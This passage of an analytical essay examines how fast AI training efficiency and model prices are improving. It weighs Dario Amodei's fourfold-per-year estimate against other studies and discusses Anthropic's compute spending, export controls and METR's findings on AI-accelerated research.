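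The post's author found the least training compute any model had used to reach each of several scores, and tracked how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16x a year by one average and about 60x by another. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of that saving.

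One commenter reasonably objected that a method whose results ranged from 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year could not be reliable, but agreed that 3x was too low for catching up. The author's best guess was 20x, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2x and 200x.

Amodei's V3 calculation is about catching up, because it estimates the cost of approaching a level that Anthropic had already reached. At 20x a year, an equally good model should cost less than a ninth as much after nine months. DeepSeek's reported cost would be that low only if Sonnet had cost at least $57 million. If Sonnet cost less, either 20x is too fast for models near the frontier, or DeepSeek was slower than the typical follower.

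### Falling prices

The price of using a model with a given level of performance has fallen faster than the compute needed to train one, by most estimates. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on almost every benchmark 15 months after GPT-4's release, at about a tenth of the price. That is a fall of 6.3x a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes work for Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks and found an average fall of 13x a year. The cost of reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

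Better training methods explain only part of this. Sellers also cut their profit margins, buy better chips and offer smaller models. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75x a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7x a year two years later, and they suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices for a given score fell 5x to 10x a year, but only about 3x after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

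Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly, by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.1. The estimate uses posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for quality. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye followed the best bargain available, whereas Zhu followed the market more broadly. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. A buyer could therefore save nothing even while the price of each token fell steeply.

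| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Time to double efficiency or halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Training cost at fixed quality, probably including chips (a guess) | 4x | 6 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute for AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.68x | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.83x | 8 months |
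| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from experiments and extrapolation | 2.1x | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given benchmark capability | 6x (1–50x) | 4.6 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least training compute that matches an older score, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–3 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given score, without competition and hardware effects | 3x | 7.6 months |
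| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a given benchmark score | 13x | 3.2 months |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1x | 11 months |

Amodei's estimate of 4x a year is well within the range of the training estimates. It is high for pre-training up to 2023 and low for catching up since then.

### Objections to the estimate

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and his argument depends on the rate he chose. If he had kept the rate at 1.68x a year, his method would have predicted a saving of only 3.0 to 3.4 times, and V3 would have looked well ahead of the trend. But he has access to measurements that nobody outside Anthropic can see, and several independent estimates are higher than his. His commercial interest is a good reason to want to see the data, but not to assume his estimate is too high.

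*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) objects that Amodei is probably counting some gains twice. Suppose Anthropic buys more chips, and the larger network runs at 40% of capacity, while the old one ran at 60%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5x multiplier, but the company is only getting the normal output from the chips it bought, so multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in compute counts the same gain twice. This worry is plausible for any estimate that combines gains from methods and hardware.

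The post is less fair when it extends 4x a year back over seven years and calls the resulting 16,000-fold gain "nuts". Amodei wrote that progress had sped up and that 4x was the rate "today".

Another possible bias comes from the way companies measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they estimate how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's best model. In his hypothetical example, this year's model used 3 units of compute and the old methods would have needed 10, a gain of about 3.3x. But this year's run was three times larger than last year's, so the comparison favors methods that work best at scale. Comparing old and new methods at last year's size gives a gain of 2.5x. Davidson expects the actual distortion to be small, and he asks companies to publish the figures needed to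 check this.

A single average also hides large differences between tasks. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7x to 10x a year for games but 16x to 19x for mathematics. Amodei concedes this, calling his scaling numbers "a crude average that ignores a lot of details". He adds that DeepSeek's models could not compare with Claude at coding.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. The paper roughly splits the saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from better use of the chips and 8x from better data. These figures are guesses, and a model as small as GPT-2 would miss gains that appear only at larger scale.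 But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data quality. If so, much of the fourfold gain came from data quality, which the memo had already named as an ingredient.

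## How Anthropic weighs compute, data and algorithms

In the September 2023 a16z interview where he predicted large gains from scaling alone, Amodei said that AI progress came from data, compute and algorithms, and that money was the biggest factor. His fourfold estimate sixteen months later gives algorithms a much larger role than that ranking suggests.

Others at Anthropic put more emphasis on how compute is used. Krishna Rao, its finance chief, treats compute as the basis of everything the company does, according to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). But he attributes Anthropic's advantage partly to how flexibly it uses its chips, moving them between developing models, speeding up its own staff's work and serving customers. Ted Moskovitz leads a team called Science of Scaling. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he says the team's job is to work out "how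 to turn compute into smarter models", and he sees methods as setting the rate at which compute becomes capability.

Jack Clark, another founder, departs furthest from the memo. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), he and Marina Favaro wrote that current trends point to an AI that designs its own successor, "given enough compute". Compute would still be essential, but its main use would be to find better methods.

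### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei's best-known essay, "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), is about what powerful AI could do for the world and doesn't really argue for scaling. Amodei writes that such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but assumes for the essay's purposes that it will come fairly soon.

In his definition of powerful AI, he says that the chips used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. He does not show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two, so a cluster can generate three tokens in the time it needs to train on one. If it trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, it could generate 90 trillion tokens in the next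 100 days, or about 10 million a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, which is somewhat faster than people read, the cluster can run about a million copies.

This is optimistic, because generating text usually keeps chips less busy than training does. The copies also share the same chips, so if each ran ten times faster, only about 100,000 could run at once.

Amodei is more cautious about what the copies could achieve. He thinks adding intelligence can help little when other inputs are scarce, just as adding pilots helps little when an air force is short of planes. He names five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. He therefore expects a huge population of AI scientists to speed up biology only about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He does not list compute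 for experiments, though it is the obvious shortage for an AI that does AI research.

### Why efficiency could raise demand for chips

Amodei argued in his essay on DeepSeek that when training gets cheaper, companies put everything they save into training smarter models, and usually raise their spending too, because smarter models are so valuable. He disagreed with the many investors who had concluded from DeepSeek's cheap models that the industry would need fewer chips. Amodei's view implies that compute and algorithms are complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes people want more of the other.

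This does not follow from the scaling curve. In his examples capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

capability = *k* × ln(compute × efficiency) = *k* × ln(compute) + *k* × ln(efficiency)

The two terms add, so a fourfold gain in efficiency adds as many points for a company with ten thousand chips as for one with a million. Likewise, extra chips add the same number of points whichever method the company uses. If every point were worth the same amount of money, better methods would not change the best training budget.

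Amodei's conclusion also requires each point to be worth more than the one before. That is plausible for a model close to doing a whole job, since an employer might pay far more for a model that does the whole job than for one that does nine-tenths of it and needs supervision. Some methods, such as the transformer, also save more compute at larger scale, which supports his conclusion. But the case for complements depends mostly on the market for intelligence, which is harder to forecast than a model's loss.

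### Export controls

Amodei concluded from this argument that DeepSeek's efficiency made US controls on chip exports more important. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If good methods spread to everyone, he reasoned, the country with more chips would stay ahead. He still held this view in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, where he called the arguments against the controls "fishy" and said that chip sales continued because so much money was at stake.

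His argument is stronger if the goal is to stay ahead than if it is to keep a particular capability out of China, because by his own estimate the compute needed for a fixed capability falls fourfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the chips would reach that capability about 20 months later (ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years). The value of controls would therefore depend on what the US did during the delay.

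A second reply is that efficiency gains may help the side with fewer chips more. If both sides gain equally from a new method, the gap in compute matters as much as before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a poorer lab can compensate: finding better algorithms and data than its rivals, copying their innovations, and training on the output of their models. The last two favor the poorer lab, so Amodei's assumption that methods help everyone equally is probably too simple. But only the first could put that lab in the lead, which is the outcome he worries about most.

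Patel also asked why the US and China should not both have powerful AI. Amodei answered that two rivals might each believe their AI would win a fight, which makes conflict more likely. Patel pointed out that this is an argument against the spread of AI to anyone.

### How much of the growth comes from algorithms

Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure grows about threefold a year, which would mean roughly 300 gigawatts in 2029. With his fourfold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 3 × 4 = 12 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the share that comes from algorithms is

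ln 4 / ln 12 = 1.39 / 2.48 ≈ 56%

Taken at face value, Amodei's two figures imply that methods account for more than half of progress. He has not published this calculation, and the figures can be combined only roughly.

The first difficulty is that gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more calculation per watt, so compute grows faster than power. The fourfold figure may also already include gains from better chips. Correcting for either lowers the share attributed to algorithms, as shown in the table, which uses Epoch AI's figure of 1.49x for yearly gains in chip performance per dollar as a stand-in for gains per watt.

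| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 3x, algorithms 4x | 12x | 56% |
| The 4x is all algorithms, and better chips add 1.49x | 18x | 48% |
| The 4x includes 1.49x from better chips | 12x | 40% |

The lower two rows are close to the 38% to 46% that came from Epoch AI's figures for spending on training runs.

The threefold figure also covers the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. If Anthropic's compute grew fivefold, algorithms would account for 46%. The difference in growth rates could reverse within a few years, because once the top labs use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can't grow faster than chip production.

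### The compute it takes to find algorithms

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so some of the credit for algorithms belongs to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labor makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute makes it about 1.37 times as fast. If compute accounts for 45% of algorithmic progress, the algorithms' share falls from 56% in the simple sum to about 31%. Compute then accounts for the other 69%, which is much closer to the memo's view.

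The exponents are assumptions, though, and the evidence is mixed. Some of the best ideas took little compute to find, including the transformer, according to OpenAI's 2018 analysis. But Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that led in small runs fell behind in large ones, and nobody can discover that without doing the large runs. In the formula, enough labor can also make up for any shortage of compute. But if an idea can't be tested below a certain scale, extra researchers will eventually have to wait for chips.

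### What Anthropic guards and what it buys

Anthropic treats its methods as valuable secrets. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the company reveals each compute multiplier only to the staff who need to know. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study its research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

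The secrecy makes commercial sense. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. A 2x multiplier that applied to all that research would be worth at least another $4.5 billion of chips every six months. A company that guards something worth that much could still believe that compute matters most, but it could hardly believe that methods don't matter.

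In February 2026 Amodei gave Patel a toy model of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers. Patel asked why it shouldn't put more into research, given how fast AI was progressing. Amodei replied that raising the training share from 50% to 70% would give only 1.4 times the training compute, and because returns are logarithmic, the extra $20 billion would buy little. He said the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. At his estimated rate of fourfold a year, improved methods deliver the same 1.4x gain in about three months.

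This is hard to reconcile with his argument about DeepSeek, which was that a smarter model is so valuable that every saving should go into training. Now he says the company should stop at about half. He told Patel that he meant diminishing returns after a company is already spending $50 billion a year. That removes the contradiction, but it also means there is a limit to how much training compute a company will want.

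The research share of Anthropic's actual spending is higher than in the toy model. In October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Downing reads it as showing that less than a third of the first-half compute bill went to serving customers. Amodei had told Patel that demand decides this split, and that a company with more than half its compute in research will lose money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for that half-year but an operating profit in the second quarter, so the rule is at best approximate.

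Anthropic told investors in the filing that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In October, press totals for its commitments ranged from $542 billion to about $800 billion, apparently because reporters counted different contracts. The filing's first amendment lists $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 times the company's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

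Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy even more compute if it expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei answered that the technology might arrive on time but the revenue a year late, and that a company that had committed to spending $1 trillion a year would then go bankrupt. His caution seems to have raised Anthropic's costs. Rijo reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and that this helped turn a profit into a loss.

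Some of the money goes toward getting more out of each chip. Forlini describes software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic says this software took years of significant investment to build. Data is harder to price because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which partly turns compute into data.

### AI-assisted research

Anthropic can also turn compute into research labor by running Claude as a researcher. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He expected the effect to keep snowballing.

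It grew faster than one would expect from those numbers. Clark and Favaro reported that by June, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, though. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that the company considered a figure above two plausible. In November Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

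METR spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. That helps reconcile its result with Amodei's modest figure in February.

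*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If so, the 56% is out of date. Suppose benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and the old pace was 12x a year. Doubling that pace gives 12², or 144x a year. If training compute still grows threefold, methods must account for the other 48x, which is 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If the pace rose by only 1.4 times, METR's lower estimate, methods account for about 11x, or 68%. It is hard to believe that methods reduce the compute needed for training in general by 48x a year, and some of the gain may be progress on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure.

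On the higher estimate, methods are improving about 2.8 times as fast as before (ln 48 / ln 4). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar range of 2.5 to 3 and estimates how much faster researchers must be working to achieve it. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about eightfold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold to account for ideas getting harder to find, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

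Self-reports of productivity gains from AI are suspect. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. METR's estimate is better evidence than either because it starts from the models Anthropic produced.

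Tadepalli objects that Cotra and METR give AI too much credit. Faster researchers want to run more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its research compute at the same time. In his model, if labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for only 55% of the resulting speed-up. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, in line with his conclusion that its share is below half. He infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, but the company's heavy spending on research makes it plausible. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because training the final model and running experiments are separate uses of chips. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had already allowed for extra research compute.
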